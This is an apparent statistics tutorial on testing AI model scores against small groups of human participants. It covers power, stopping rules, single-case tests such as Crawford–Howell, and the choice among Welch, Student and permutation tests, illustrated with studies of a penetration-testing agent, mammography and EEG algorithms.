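A power calculation needs a target gap and a standard deviation for each side. *Guidelines for effective sample size determination* (Lenth, 2001) gives a blood-pressure example. The target, a 15-point drop, comes from the experiment's goals, and the standard deviation of 20 comes from past experiments with similar subjects and instruments.

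A small pilot is a poor source for the target gap. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn that pilot estimates are noisy, and that pilots with results interesting enough to follow up tend to have overestimated the effect. They also have doubts about using the smallest important difference, because the true difference may be smaller still. A study sized to detect the smallest important difference would then probably miss the true gap, though that matters less if a gap that small wouldn't change anyone's decision.

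A pilot can help with the standard deviations, but its estimates are uncertain too. If the eight invented participants were a pilot, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation of 3.89 points would run from about 2.6 to 7.9 (assuming normally distributed scores). The number of people needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the upper end implies about four times as many participants as the estimate does. With three runs, the interval is much wider relative to the estimate, at roughly 0.6 to 7.6 around MM-ToolSandBox's 1.21. A cautious planner could use the upper limit of a one-sided 80% confidence interval. For the eight participants that is about 5.3 points, which calls for 1.8 times as many people as the estimate does.

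Earlier results on the same test can be a better guide than a new pilot. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examines how much less precise a benchmark score becomes when many of its problems are variants of a few templates. With 100 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each problem had its own template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. Pilots on 15 questions predicted this increase well on average, but individual pilots ranged from 13% too low to 16% too high. Overestimating a standard deviation by 16% makes the calculated sample size 35% too large. For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu needed no new pilot because the public results of ten earlier systems predicted the typical increase for other systems to within 3% in most of the designs tested. Results from three earlier systems did nearly as well.

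People's scores on a test are published less often than models' scores, and the spread of scores measured in students may not hold for experts. So the human side is usually the one worth paying to pilot.

### Significant results from small studies exaggerate

Low power hides real gaps and distorts the ones a study finds. With five runs and five participants, an observed gap is significant only if it exceeds 1.46 standard deviations. If the true gap is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction is at least 2.9 times the true gap, measured in the sample's own standard deviations. Only about 11% of such studies reach significance, and roughly one in thirty of those puts the wrong side ahead.

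In the invented data, if the spreads stay fixed, a gap must be at least about 3.45 points to be significant. If the model's true lead were the observed 2.5 points, any repeat of the study that found a significant lead would overstate it by more than a third. A reader who saw only the significant studies would consistently overestimate the lead, even if every researcher had been honest.

Gelman and Francis Tuerlinckx named these two problems in 2000, and Gelman returned to them with Carlin in 2014. A *Type M* (magnitude) error is an overestimate of an effect's size. It is measured by the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. A *Type S* (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. Gelman and Carlin calculate the risk of each by choosing a plausible true effect from outside evidence, then using the study's standard error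 to work out what significant results would look like across many repetitions of the study. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is 1.12 and sign errors are extremely rare. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs below about 10%.

Their main example is a published study of almost 3,000 respondents, which reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter than other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research on the sex ratio suggested that any true difference would be well under 1 point, which is far too small for even a sample of this size to measure reliably. Even if the difference were a full point, a significant result from that study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference about eightfold on average.

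Statisticians disagree about how useful these calculations are. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, calls Type S errors conceptually incoherent and would rather teach researchers the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that can be significant (the 1.46 above). Gelman replied that he still recommends the calculations to researchers who select results by significance, though he rarely does so in his own applied work. Both accept that selecting significant results from small samples inflates the estimated effects, so the dispute makes little difference here. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Card and colleagues for the same problem on GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark.

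Manglik and colleagues gave each software engineer in their study a report on an agent's failures, written by either the researchers' new system or a rival one. In the first experiment, with six engineers per group, those with the new system's reports scored 57.4% and the others 43.2% (p = 0.016), a gap of 1.89 standard deviations. They calculate that six per group gives 80% power only for gaps of about 1.8 standard deviations or more, and no gap below about 1.3 could have been significant. The result held when any one engineer was removed, but that check can't show whether the gap is exaggerated. The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gap runs from 3.6 to 24.8 points. The study therefore gives reasonably good evidence that the new reports helped, but only a very rough estimate of how much.

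The second experiment used a harder benchmark and eight engineers per group. The groups scored 20.5% and 18.4%, a gap of 1.06 standard deviations (p = 0.053). With eight people per group, the test has 80% power only for gaps of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

### Power calculated afterwards

Manglik and colleagues also describe the second experiment as underpowered for the gap it observed. As Greenland and colleagues warned, that only restates the p-value. A gap that lands almost exactly on the significance cut-off always has an observed power of about 50%, because if it were the true gap, about half of repeated studies would reach significance. Manglik and colleagues' figure of 1.5 standard deviations is informative because it depends on the group sizes and the chosen error rates, not on the result.

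In the invented data, if we treat the observed gap of 2.5 points as the true gap, the power is about 31%. Any study with these sample sizes and p = 0.14 would give about the same figure, whatever the true gap, so the low power is not evidence that the model is better and the study was too small to show it. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found many publications that recommended using power calculations to interpret non-significant results, and called the approach fundamentally flawed.

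A power calculation can go wrong whether it is made before or after a study if it rests on a bad estimate of the effect. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that critics often treat all calculations made afterward as suspect and all those made beforehand as sound. An evaluator who forgot to plan can still calculate the design's power to detect a 3-point gap, as long as the 3 points come from outside the data. Here the power is about 40%, which helps readers judge how seriously to take a non-significant result. The confidence interval of −0.9 to 5.9 points is more informative because it shows which gaps remain plausible.

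### Fixing when to stop

The evaluator should fix the sample sizes before looking at any comparison. Testing after each batch, then stopping if p is below 0.05 and collecting more if it isn't, raises the false positive rate. With equal batches and an ordinary test at 0.05 after each one, the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis at some point is about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Evaluators are most tempted to do this with model runs, because five more may cost a few dollars and take an afternoon.

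A stopping rule that ignores the scores does not cause this problem. For example, the evaluator could stop at sixteen participants or at the end of March, whichever comes first. Stopping once the confidence interval is narrow enough is also much safer than stopping once the result is significant. With few people, however, the study then tends to end when their scores happen to vary little, so the final interval can be too narrow.

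An evaluator who wants the option of stopping early for a clear result can decide in advance when to test the data and use a stricter p-value cut-off each time. For two equally spaced tests, a cut-off of about 0.029 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. For five tests, the cut-off is about 0.016. These values come from large-sample theory and are only approximate for groups this small. *Anytime-valid* tests control the false-positive rate whenever the evaluator chooses to stop, but they require stronger evidence at any given sample size. Zeng and colleagues point to one called PACE, which is designed for deciding repeatedly whether a changed agent is really better.

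For most small comparisons with people, one analysis at a fixed size is enough. A plan for the invented test might specify sixteen participants, twenty runs and a single statistical test at the end. This design would detect a gap of about 3.1 points with 80% power. The plan should also include rules for when the evaluator may replace a run. For example, the evaluator can repeat a run that crashed because of a network fault, provided they decide to do so without seeing its score.

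## Placing a single run among a group of participants

When a task is long or expensive, the evaluator may have only one run of the model. One run gives no estimate of how much the model's score varies, so the evaluator cannot use the two-sample comparison used for the invented data. The evaluator can still test whether the score would be unusual for a person from the same population, or whether it differs from the average person's score. These tests can give very different results on the same data, such as a p-value of 0.28 for the first and 0.004 for the second.

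### One agent and ten professionals

Both numbers come from a study of penetration testing, in which someone tries, with permission, to break into a computer system and report its weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test a university network of about 8,000 machines. (This Lin is not the psychologist cited earlier.) They scored each finding for technical difficulty and for seriousness, giving 8 points for the seriousness of a critical flaw and 1 for that of an informational one. The professionals each did about ten hours of active work, and their total scores were 111.4, 90.0, 85.8, 68.4, 65.0, 53.0, 48.0, 39.0, 26.4 and 25.4.

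The researchers had built an agent called ARTEMIS and ran it once in each of two configurations, which used different language models. Counting only the first ten hours of each run, the stronger configuration scored 95.2 and the weaker one 53.2. The abstract says that ARTEMIS placed second overall and outperformed nine of the ten participants. That is true of the stronger configuration. The weaker one outperformed five, and its lead over the fifth was 0.2 points. (These were 2025 models, and newer ones have since beaten the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.)

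Lin and colleagues ran no hypothesis tests because they considered their samples too small for adequate power. The tests below are new calculations from the scores they published.

### Would the score be unusual for a professional?

The ten professionals averaged 61.2 points, with a standard deviation of 28.4. The stronger agent scored 34.0 points above their mean, or 1.20 standard deviations (its *z-score*). If scores followed a normal curve, about 12% of such professionals would score higher than the agent.

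That calculation treats the mean and standard deviation of ten people as if they were those of all professionals. A test that Crawford and Howell introduced to neuropsychology in 1998 corrects for this. Neuropsychologists often compare one patient who has a particular brain injury with a small group of healthy people, which is the same statistical problem as comparing one run with a few participants.

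The null hypothesis is that the single score, x, is one more draw from the population that supplied the n participants. If that population has standard deviation σ, then x varies around the population average with variance σ². The participants' mean varies around the same average with variance σ²/n. The two are independent, so the variance of the difference between them is σ² + σ²/n. Putting the participants' own standard deviation, s, in place of the unknown σ gives:

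t = (x − mean) / (s√(1 + 1/n)), with n − 1 degrees of freedom

This is an ordinary two-sample t-test in which one sample has a single member, and all the information about spread comes from the other.

The z-score leaves out the 1/n term, which accounts for uncertainty in the participants' mean, and ignores the uncertainty in s. Rittmo and McIntosh explain in *The R package singcar* that a small sample underestimates the population's variance more often than it overestimates it, so z-scores tend to be too large. The table shows how much these problems affect the result for a score two standard deviations above the participants' mean, and how far above the mean a score must be to reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided test.

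| Participants | Estimated share of people scoring higher than mean + 2s | Distance above the mean needed for p < 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 11% | 5.0 standard deviations |
| 5 | 7.1% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 3.3% | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 2.3% | 2.0 |

The z-score gives 2.3% in every row. With five participants, the correct estimate is three times as high. An evaluator who called any score more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean "significant" would wrongly flag 15% of ordinary people when the group has five participants and 9% when it has ten.

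For the agent, t = 34.0/(28.4 × √1.1) = 1.14 with 9 degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.28. A score like this would not be unusual for a professional.

Half of the p-value, 0.14, also estimates the share of professionals who would score higher than the agent did. Rittmo and McIntosh prove this as follows. Subtracting the participants' mean from both a new person's score and the agent's score, x, and then dividing both by s√(1 + 1/n), doesn't change which is larger. The new person's score then follows the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and x becomes the test statistic. The share of people above x is therefore the area of the t-distribution above the test statistic, which is the one-sided p-value.

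The estimate of 14% is rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 36%, so the agent's score might be in the top fiftieth of professionals or only in the top third. The free R package singcar calculates such intervals and includes a Bayesian version of the test that can adjust for other characteristics of the participants. That could help when their experience varies a lot, though ten participants are too few for much adjustment.

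Crawford and Garthwaite (2012), in *Single case research in neuropsychology*, show that the Crawford–Howell test is equivalent, as a significance test, to checking whether the score falls outside a *prediction interval*, the range expected to contain one new person's score. For these professionals the 95% prediction interval runs from −6 to 129. The agent would have needed to score about 17 points more than the best professional to fall outside it. (The negative lower end is a reminder that a normal curve fits scores like these only approximately.)

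Recruiting more professionals would make little difference. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the agent would still need about 117 points to reach significance, even with unlimited participants, because the test compares its score with the spread among people, which does not shrink as more are recruited. A model that reliably outscored 90% of professionals would usually fall short of significance on this test, so p = 0.28 gives no reason to think that the agent is average.

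### Does the score differ from the average?

For a comparison with the average professional, the relevant uncertainty is the standard error of the professionals' mean, which does shrink as more of them take part. The usual method is the *one-sample t-test*:

t = (x − mean) / (s/√n), with n − 1 degrees of freedom

Here the standard error is 28.4/√10 = 9.0 points, so t = 3.78 and p = 0.004. The 95% confidence interval for the professionals' true average is 41 to 82, well below 95.2.

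The one-sample test has the same numerator and degrees of freedom as the Crawford–Howell test, but its denominator is smaller, which makes t 3.3 times as large with ten participants. According to the CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls*, the one-sample test treats the single score as a constant with no variance of its own. The result of p = 0.004 is therefore evidence that professionals would on average score less than 95.2 on this network. It is evidence about the agent only if 95.2 is the agent's true average, which is unknown.

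Another run might not score close to 95.2. Nine of the agent's 11 submissions were valid, so each valid finding was worth about 10.6 points on average, and a run that missed two of them would have scored about 74. With a single run, the squared standard error of the gap is s_M² + s²/n, where s_M is the standard deviation of the agent's scores across runs. If s_M were about 15 points or more, the 34-point gap would no longer be significant at 0.05. A standard deviation of 15 points is roughly half the spread among the professionals, and gaining or losing one or two findings per run could produce it. I would therefore read this result as moderate rather than strong evidence that the agent beats the average professional on this network, despite the p-value of 0.004.

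In the invented data, the five runs scored from 12 to 16 against a human mean of 11.5, so a comparison based on one run can depend a lot on which run the evaluator happens to have.

| The only run | Crawford–Howell p | One-sample p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 14 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.014 |

An evaluator testing this model could have reported a significant lead over the average person after drawing the 16, but not after drawing the 12. The middle row matches the p-value of 0.11 found earlier for unlimited runs averaging 14 because both calculations treat the model's score as exact.

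More runs would have been affordable in the penetration-testing study, at least in computing costs. A full 16-hour run of the stronger configuration cost $944, so four more would have cost about $3,800, compared with the $20,000 paid to the professionals. A researcher also had to watch each session in case the agent damaged the live network, which would have added to the cost. Repeats would have helped to explain the 42-point difference between the two ARTEMIS configurations. Lin and colleagues attribute it to the strength of the underlying models, which may well be right, but with one run of each, luck is another possible explanation. They were more cautious about Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where they attributed the difference between 48.6% and 45.9% to sampling variance.

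Using the one-sample test to decide whether a score is unusual for a person flags far too many ordinary scores. If ten more professionals' scores were drawn from the same population, about five of them would differ significantly from the mean of the original ten. With a comparison group of 100, more than eight in ten would, because the larger group gives a more precise mean and so even small differences from it become significant. Crawford and Garthwaite examined five t-based methods that neuropsychologists had used for single patients. Three were forms of the same method, which produced false positives even more often than the z-score does.

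### "Beat nine of ten"

A claim about rank doesn't require assuming that scores are normally distributed. Suppose again that the agent's score is another draw from the professionals' population. Then all eleven scores are interchangeable, and if there are no ties, the agent is equally likely to finish in any of the eleven places. It would finish first or second with probability 2/11, or 18%. This is reassuringly close to the 14% from the Crawford–Howell test, which makes different assumptions.

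Even first place would have been weak evidence by this standard, because a run drawn from the same population as the participants would come first 9% of the time. That probability falls to 5% only once there are 19 participants. The stronger ARTEMIS configuration was also the best of eight agent configurations in the study, which makes a high place by luck even more likely.

"Nine of ten" is a very imprecise estimate of the share of professionals the agent would beat. If we treat the agent's score of 95.2 as fixed, the 95% confidence interval for the share of professionals who would score below it runs from about 55% to almost 100%. The interval based on the normal curve, 64% to 98%, is a little narrower because it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

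Ranks can also change abruptly. The agent was 5.2 points ahead of the professional in third place, about half the value of an average finding. With one fewer average finding, it would have scored 84.6 points and fallen behind two more people, and the headline would have been "beat seven of ten".

Lin and colleagues disclose in a footnote that the top-scoring professional had done a good deal of reconnaissance on the network before receiving the study's virtual machine. Without that person, the agent would rank first of ten, which happens by chance 10% of the time, and the Crawford–Howell p-value would fall from 0.28 to 0.15, which still isn't significant. An evaluator should decide what counts as a disqualifying head start before seeing whom that would exclude.

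The data support the descriptive claim that one run of the agent scored higher than nine of the ten professionals who tested this network.

### Several readers, one algorithm and the same cases

The restriction to "this network" is important. ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces, and eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page that the agent never used properly. Both ARTEMIS configurations, but none of the professionals, broke into an old server that modern web browsers refused to load. On a network with more old servers and fewer graphical interfaces, the agent would probably have gained on all ten people at once. None of the tests above accounts for this effect of the choice of network, and a study of one network doesn't provide the data to estimate it.

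Radiologists have a method for this problem because many doctors usually read the same images in their studies. In *Standalone CAD* (computer-aided detection), Chakraborty applies it to an algorithm that looks for tumours in mammograms. In the worked example, nine radiologists and the algorithm read the same 200 cases, 80 of which contained a malignant mass.

The evaluator first scores all nine radiologists and the algorithm on the full set of cases, then subtracts the algorithm's score from each radiologist's. One measure is the share of tumours a reader locates when raising a false alarm on 20% of healthy cases. The algorithm scored 0.592 on this measure and the radiologists averaged 0.710, an average difference of 0.119.

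A *random-reader, fixed-case* analysis treats the nine radiologists as a sample of all radiologists but treats the 200 cases as the only ones of interest. This is again the one-sample t-test. The variance of the nine differences is 0.00281, so the squared standard error is 0.00281/9 = 0.00031, and p = 0.00015.

A *random-reader, random-case* analysis treats the cases as a sample too. A different 200 mammograms could have changed the algorithm's score and so moved all nine differences together, which the spread among them can't reveal. The analysis measures this shared movement with a covariance, C, which describes how far any two radiologists' differences would rise and fall together from one set of cases to another. For J readers:

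squared standard error = (variance of the differences)/J + C

There is only one set of cases, so the analyst estimates C with a *jackknife*, leaving out one case at a time, recalculating all the scores, and measuring how they vary together. C is 0.00307 here, about ten times the radiologists' contribution. Including it raises the standard error from 0.018 to 0.058 and the p-value from 0.00015 to 0.042. Adding radiologists shrinks only their own contribution, so even an unlimited number would bring the standard error down only to 0.055.

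Chakraborty reports four measures, and the p-value rises on all of them:

| Measure | Algorithm | Radiologists' average | p, readers only | p, readers and cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tumours located, 5% false alarms | 0.450 | 0.493 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Tumours located, 20% false alarms | 0.592 | 0.710 | 0.00015 | 0.042 |
| Tumours located, no limit on false alarms | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.00043 | 0.041 |
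| AUC | 0.817 | 0.849 | 0.012 | 0.32 |

AUC is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. It ignores whether the reader pointed to the right place. Using AUC, a researcher who held the cases fixed would conclude that radiologists are better than the algorithm, while one who allowed for new cases would find little evidence either way. The p-values for two of the four measures stay just below 0.05, so the researcher also needs to choose the measure in advance.

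An earlier mammography study with four radiologists copied the algorithm's ratings four times and entered the copies as four more readers, to account for variation between cases. Chakraborty found that this method gives the correct p-value, even though it looks like pseudoreplication, because the software's model allows for the resemblance between the copies. But the analysis also gave an estimate of zero for the variation between radiologists, which is plainly wrong, so its variance estimates are unsuitable for planning a later study.

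Chakraborty's method treats the algorithm's score on a given set of cases as fixed because repeated passes over the same mammograms vary much less than radiologists do. A language model's scores may vary much more between runs than the mammogram algorithm's. An evaluator with several runs can average their scores before taking the difference from the participants' scores, then add the variance between runs, divided by the number of runs, to the squared standard error. A single run gives no estimate of this variance, so the term is left out and the p-value is too small.

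### A percentile of seven experts

A test set can contain hundreds of cases but very few that matter for a particular score. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) compared an algorithm made by the company Ceribell with seven experts who read EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Electrographic status epilepticus is a prolonged or near-continuous seizure. A majority of the experts saw it in only eight of the 604 recordings.

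*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a reader detects. The algorithm detected seven of the eight, for a sensitivity of 87.5%, which the study places in the 80th percentile of the human readers. The experts' own sensitivities were 12.5%, 40%, 75%, 75%, 80%, 87.5% and 100%. If we rank the algorithm among all eight scores and average the places of those that tie, it comes out at the 81st percentile, close to the published figure. The same rule shows what a single recording could do:

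| Recordings the algorithm detected | Sensitivity | Percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 50th |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 81st |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 94th |

With one more miss, the algorithm would have seemed average among the experts rather than better than most of them. The experts' sensitivities are just as coarse, and not all of them are based on the same recordings. Two of the seven experts read only 382 of the 604 recordings, and their sensitivities of 40% and 80% correspond to two and four detections out of five.

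The experts also helped to decide which recordings counted as positive, so Alsherbini and colleagues compared each expert with the majority of the others. The number of positive recordings ranged from three to eight, depending on which expert they left out. The algorithm's sensitivity was higher than the expert's in five of these comparisons and the same in two (p = 0.039). All seven comparisons share one algorithm and many of the same few positive recordings, so they provide much less evidence than seven independent comparisons would.

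A further analysis used majorities of three experts, drawn from the five who had read everything, and resampled them 5,000 times. The median sensitivity was 71.4% for the algorithm and 50% for the remaining experts (p < 0.001). However, five people can form only ten different groups of three, and the number of positive recordings ranged from 4 to 18 depending on the group. Resampling doesn't add experts or patients, so this p-value deserves much less weight than its size suggests. Alsherbini and colleagues also warn that a small number of positive cases may have disproportionately influenced the results.

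The algorithm's *specificity*, the share of negative recordings it classified as negative, was 93.9%. This was calculated from 596 recordings, so one recording changes it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Six of the seven experts scored between 98.3% and 100%, and the other scored 86.1%. The study places the algorithm at the 25th percentile, but any score from 86.2% to 98.2% would have given it the same rank. With so few experts, listing all seven scores beside the algorithm's, with the number of cases behind each, is more informative than a percentile.

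## Testing scores from several runs against several participants

An evaluator with several runs can see how much the model's score varies, and can therefore compare the runs and the participants directly as two samples. Four common tests for this comparison give different p-values on the invented data, but none is significant.

| Test | Two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Welch's t-test | 0.14 |
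| Mann–Whitney test | 0.18 |
| Student's t-test | 0.20 |
| Permutation test on the averages | 0.22 |

With other data, the choice of test can determine whether a difference is significant. With three runs and three participants, the Mann–Whitney and permutation tests cannot give p < 0.05, however large the difference in scores.

### Welch's t-test, step by step

The p-value of 0.14 quoted so far comes from Welch's t-test. The test statistic, t, is the gap divided by its standard error, here 1.62. The *degrees of freedom* (df) express how reliable the estimated standard error is. They depend on how much the runs and the participants each contribute to the squared standard error, v_M = 0.50 and v_H = 1.89:

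df = (v_M + v_H)² / (v_M²/(n_M − 1) + v_H²/(n_H − 1)) = 5.73/0.574 ≈ 10

The degrees of freedom in Welch's test always lie between the smaller group's number of scores minus one (here 4) and the total number of scores minus two (here 11). They depend on the observed spreads, so they change from sample to sample. Derrick, Toher and White (2016), in *Why Welch's test is Type I error robust*, attribute the test's steady false-positive rate to this dependence.

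In a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, 14% of values lie more than 1.62 from zero in either direction, so the p-value is 0.14. The middle 95% lie within 2.23 of zero, so 2.23 is the multiplier used to calculate the interval of −0.9 to 5.9 points.

Welch's test assumes that the scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, but not that the model's scores and the people's scores have equal variance. It needs only the mean, standard deviation and number of scores on each side, so it works when an earlier study published its human results only in that form. For this reason, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in healthcare decisions, used Welch's test to compare people with language models.

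### When pooling the spreads goes wrong

Student's t-test assumes that both groups have the same true standard deviation and combines their scores to estimate it. For the invented data, the pooled standard deviation is √((10 + 106)/11) = 3.25 points. The standard error is 3.25 × √(1/5 + 1/8) = 1.85, so t = 1.35 with 11 degrees of freedom and p = 0.20.

Pooling the variances overstates how much the runs vary and understates how much the people vary. Here the people are the larger and more variable group, so the pooled standard error is too large. If the observed spreads were the true ones, Student's test would reject a true null hypothesis in only about 3% of such studies.

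The error goes the other way when there are many runs whose scores vary little and few people whose scores vary a lot. Suppose the evaluator had 20 runs and 5 participants, with the same true spreads as before. The gap's true standard error would be 1.78 points, nearly all of it from the five people. But the pooled estimate would depend mostly on the 20 runs, so Student's test would typically give a standard error of about 1.08 points. It would give a significant result in about 23% of studies where no true difference existed, while the rate for Welch's test would stay close to 5%. An evaluator can easily end up with this design, because extra runs are easy to add.

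de Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, simulated both tests 100,000 times for each of several designs with two to five scores per side. These are the false-positive rates for normally distributed scores at a nominal 5%. In the last three rows, one side's standard deviation is four times the other's.

| Scores | Student | Welch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 against 2, equal spreads | 4.9% | 2.3% |
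| 3 against 3, equal spreads | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| 5 against 5, equal spreads | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| 3 against 3, unequal spreads | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| 2 steady against 5 variable | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| 5 steady against 2 variable | 27.1% | 10.4% |

de Winter concluded that a t-test is acceptable even with two scores per side if the true difference is very large, and generally preferred Student's version because it has more power. With three scores per side, equal spreads and a true gap of two standard deviations, Student's test detected the gap 46% of the time and Welch's 37%. But an evaluator has little reason to expect runs and people to vary equally. With two steady scores against five variable ones, Welch's test was also the more powerful of the two, detecting a gap of 1.5 times the larger standard deviation 65% of the time against 35%.

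Neither test works well with five steady runs and two participants, because two people give almost no information about how much people vary. Welch's test produces false positives at twice the nominal rate, and its power is so low that it missed a gap of ten times the participants' standard deviation almost a quarter of the time.

In *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test*, Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) recommend Welch's test as the default. They found that it controls false positives better when the groups' spreads differ and loses little compared with Student's test when the spreads are equal. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) made the same recommendation after comparing six tests on simulated and real training runs.

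The main objection is that scores may be skewed, as when most people in a group do fairly well and a few give up early. A small sample often misses the rare low scores, which makes the average too high and the standard deviation too low. Colas and colleagues found false-positive rates of around 10% for t-tests when one of the two sets of scores was skewed, and suggest a significance cut-off of 0.01 when in doubt. *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test* (de Winter, 2025) reports that Welch's test gives too many false positives when scores are skewed and the groups differ in size. *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's*, a post on the mailing list for the statistical software R, raises a similar objection and suggests generally using Student's test instead.

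de Winter also argues that two groups with exactly equal averages but different spreads are implausible in the first place, so false positives in that case matter less. That is a fair point about the p-value, but pooling also gives a confidence interval of the wrong width, whether or not the true averages are equal. For a comparison of steady runs with variable people, Welch's test is still the better default, and a plot of every score will show whether one or two participants are producing the result.

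When the groups are the same size, Student's and Welch's t-tests give the same t and differ only in their degrees of freedom. Manglik and colleagues' first experiment had six engineers per group and gave t = 3.27. Welch's test used 6.35 degrees of freedom and gave p = 0.016, whereas Student's test would have used 10 and given p = 0.008. The drop from 10 to 6.35 implies that one group's standard deviation was about 2.7 times the other's.

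### Listing every split

A permutation test doesn't require normally distributed scores. Suppose an evaluator has three runs, scoring 14, 15 and 16, and three participants, scoring 8, 11 and 13. There are 20 ways to choose three of these six scores. If the model and the people have the same distribution of scores, each set of three was equally likely to be the model's. Each row below covers two of these sets, because either half of a split could be the model's scores.

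| One group | Other group | Gap in averages | Gap if swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14, 15, 16 | 8, 11, 13 | 4.33 | −4.33 |
| 13, 15, 16 | 8, 11, 14 | 3.67 | −3.67 |
| 13, 14, 16 | 8, 11, 15 | 3.00 | −3.00 |
| 11, 15, 16 | 8, 13, 14 | 2.33 | −2.33 |
| 13, 14, 15 | 8, 11, 16 | 2.33 | −2.33 |
| 11, 14, 16 | 8, 13, 15 | 1.67 | −1.67 |
| 11, 13, 16 | 8, 14, 15 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 11, 14, 15 | 8, 13, 16 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
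| 8, 15, 16 | 11, 13, 14 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 11, 13, 15 | 8, 14, 16 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The observed gap is 4.33 points. Two of the 20 splits have a gap at least that large in either direction, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. On the same six scores, Welch's t-test gives p = 0.08 and Student's gives p = 0.050.

The thirteen scores in the full invented data can be split into groups of five and eight in 1,287 ways. The gap between the groups is at least 2.5 points, in either direction, in 280 of these splits, so p = 0.22.

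The *Mann–Whitney test* applies the same procedure to the order of the scores instead of their sizes. It compares every run with every participant and counts the pairings the run wins, with a tie counting as half. The model wins 28 of the 40 pairings and ties 3, for a total of 29.5, against 20 expected by chance. The total is at least as far from 20 as 29.5 is in 235 of the 1,287 splits, so p = 0.18. This p-value would not change if the best participant had scored 20 instead of 18, so the test suits ratings, where only the order may be meaningful. The test is a comparison of medians, as textbooks often describe it, only if the two distributions have the same shape.

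### The smallest p-value a test can return

The most extreme result possible is that every run beats every participant. Without ties, exactly one split produces it and exactly one produces the reverse. The smallest two-sided p-value is therefore:

smallest p = 2 / number of splits, where number of splits = (n_M + n_H)! / (n_M! × n_H!)

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1.

| Runs and participants | Splits | Smallest two-sided p-value |
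| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 against 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 against 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 3 against 4 | 35 | 0.057 |
| 3 against 5 | 56 | 0.036 |
| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs and three participants, even a model that gets full marks every time while nobody scores above zero has p = 0.10. "Not significant" is then the only possible result, so it says nothing about the model. An evaluator who plans to use one of these tests needs at least four scores on each side, or three and five. (Ties between the groups can raise the minimum. When the groups differ in size, a permutation test on averages can sometimes return half the listed value, because the reverse split has a smaller gap. Doubling the one-sided p-value avoids relying on this.)

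A one-sided test would halve the smallest possible p-value, to exactly 0.05 for three runs against three participants. It is legitimate only if the evaluator had a good reason, before seeing the scores, to test only one direction. In *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, a tutorial at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Hermann, Hu and Mozer warn, "Your wish that your model is better is insufficient."

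Software that uses a large-sample approximation can return p-values below the exact test's minimum. If all three runs beat all three participants, the usual normal approximation to the Mann–Whitney test gives p = 0.0495 without a continuity correction. A t-test on the ranks, which de Winter used as a stand-in for the Mann–Whitney test, gives 0.021. When there is no true difference, one group of three lies entirely above the other in 10% of studies, close to the 9.9% false-positive rate that de Winter simulated for the t-test on ranks.

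In simulations by Colas and colleagues, the exact Mann–Whitney test had zero power with three scores per side, even for a gap of two standard deviations. They also advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs because theirs produced too many false positives. That must be a fault in how they ran the test, because they report that it detected a half-standard-deviation gap 30% of the time with two runs per side. At that size, a permutation test that lists every possible split of the scores can't return a p-value below 0.33.

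*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) calculates exact Mann–Whitney p-values only for conditions with at least three runs, and treats results from conditions with two runs as descriptive. Manglik and colleagues reported p-values from two tests for their second experiment, 0.065 from an exact Mann–Whitney test and 0.053 from Welch's test. Readers can be more confident in a borderline result when two tests with different assumptions roughly agree.

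### Why unequal spreads mislead both tests

Listing every split gives an exact p-value for the null hypothesis that runs and people have the same distribution of scores. According to *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021), this doesn't generally make the test valid for the hypothesis that their averages are equal. The evaluator often knows beforehand that the distributions differ, because scores vary less between runs than between people.

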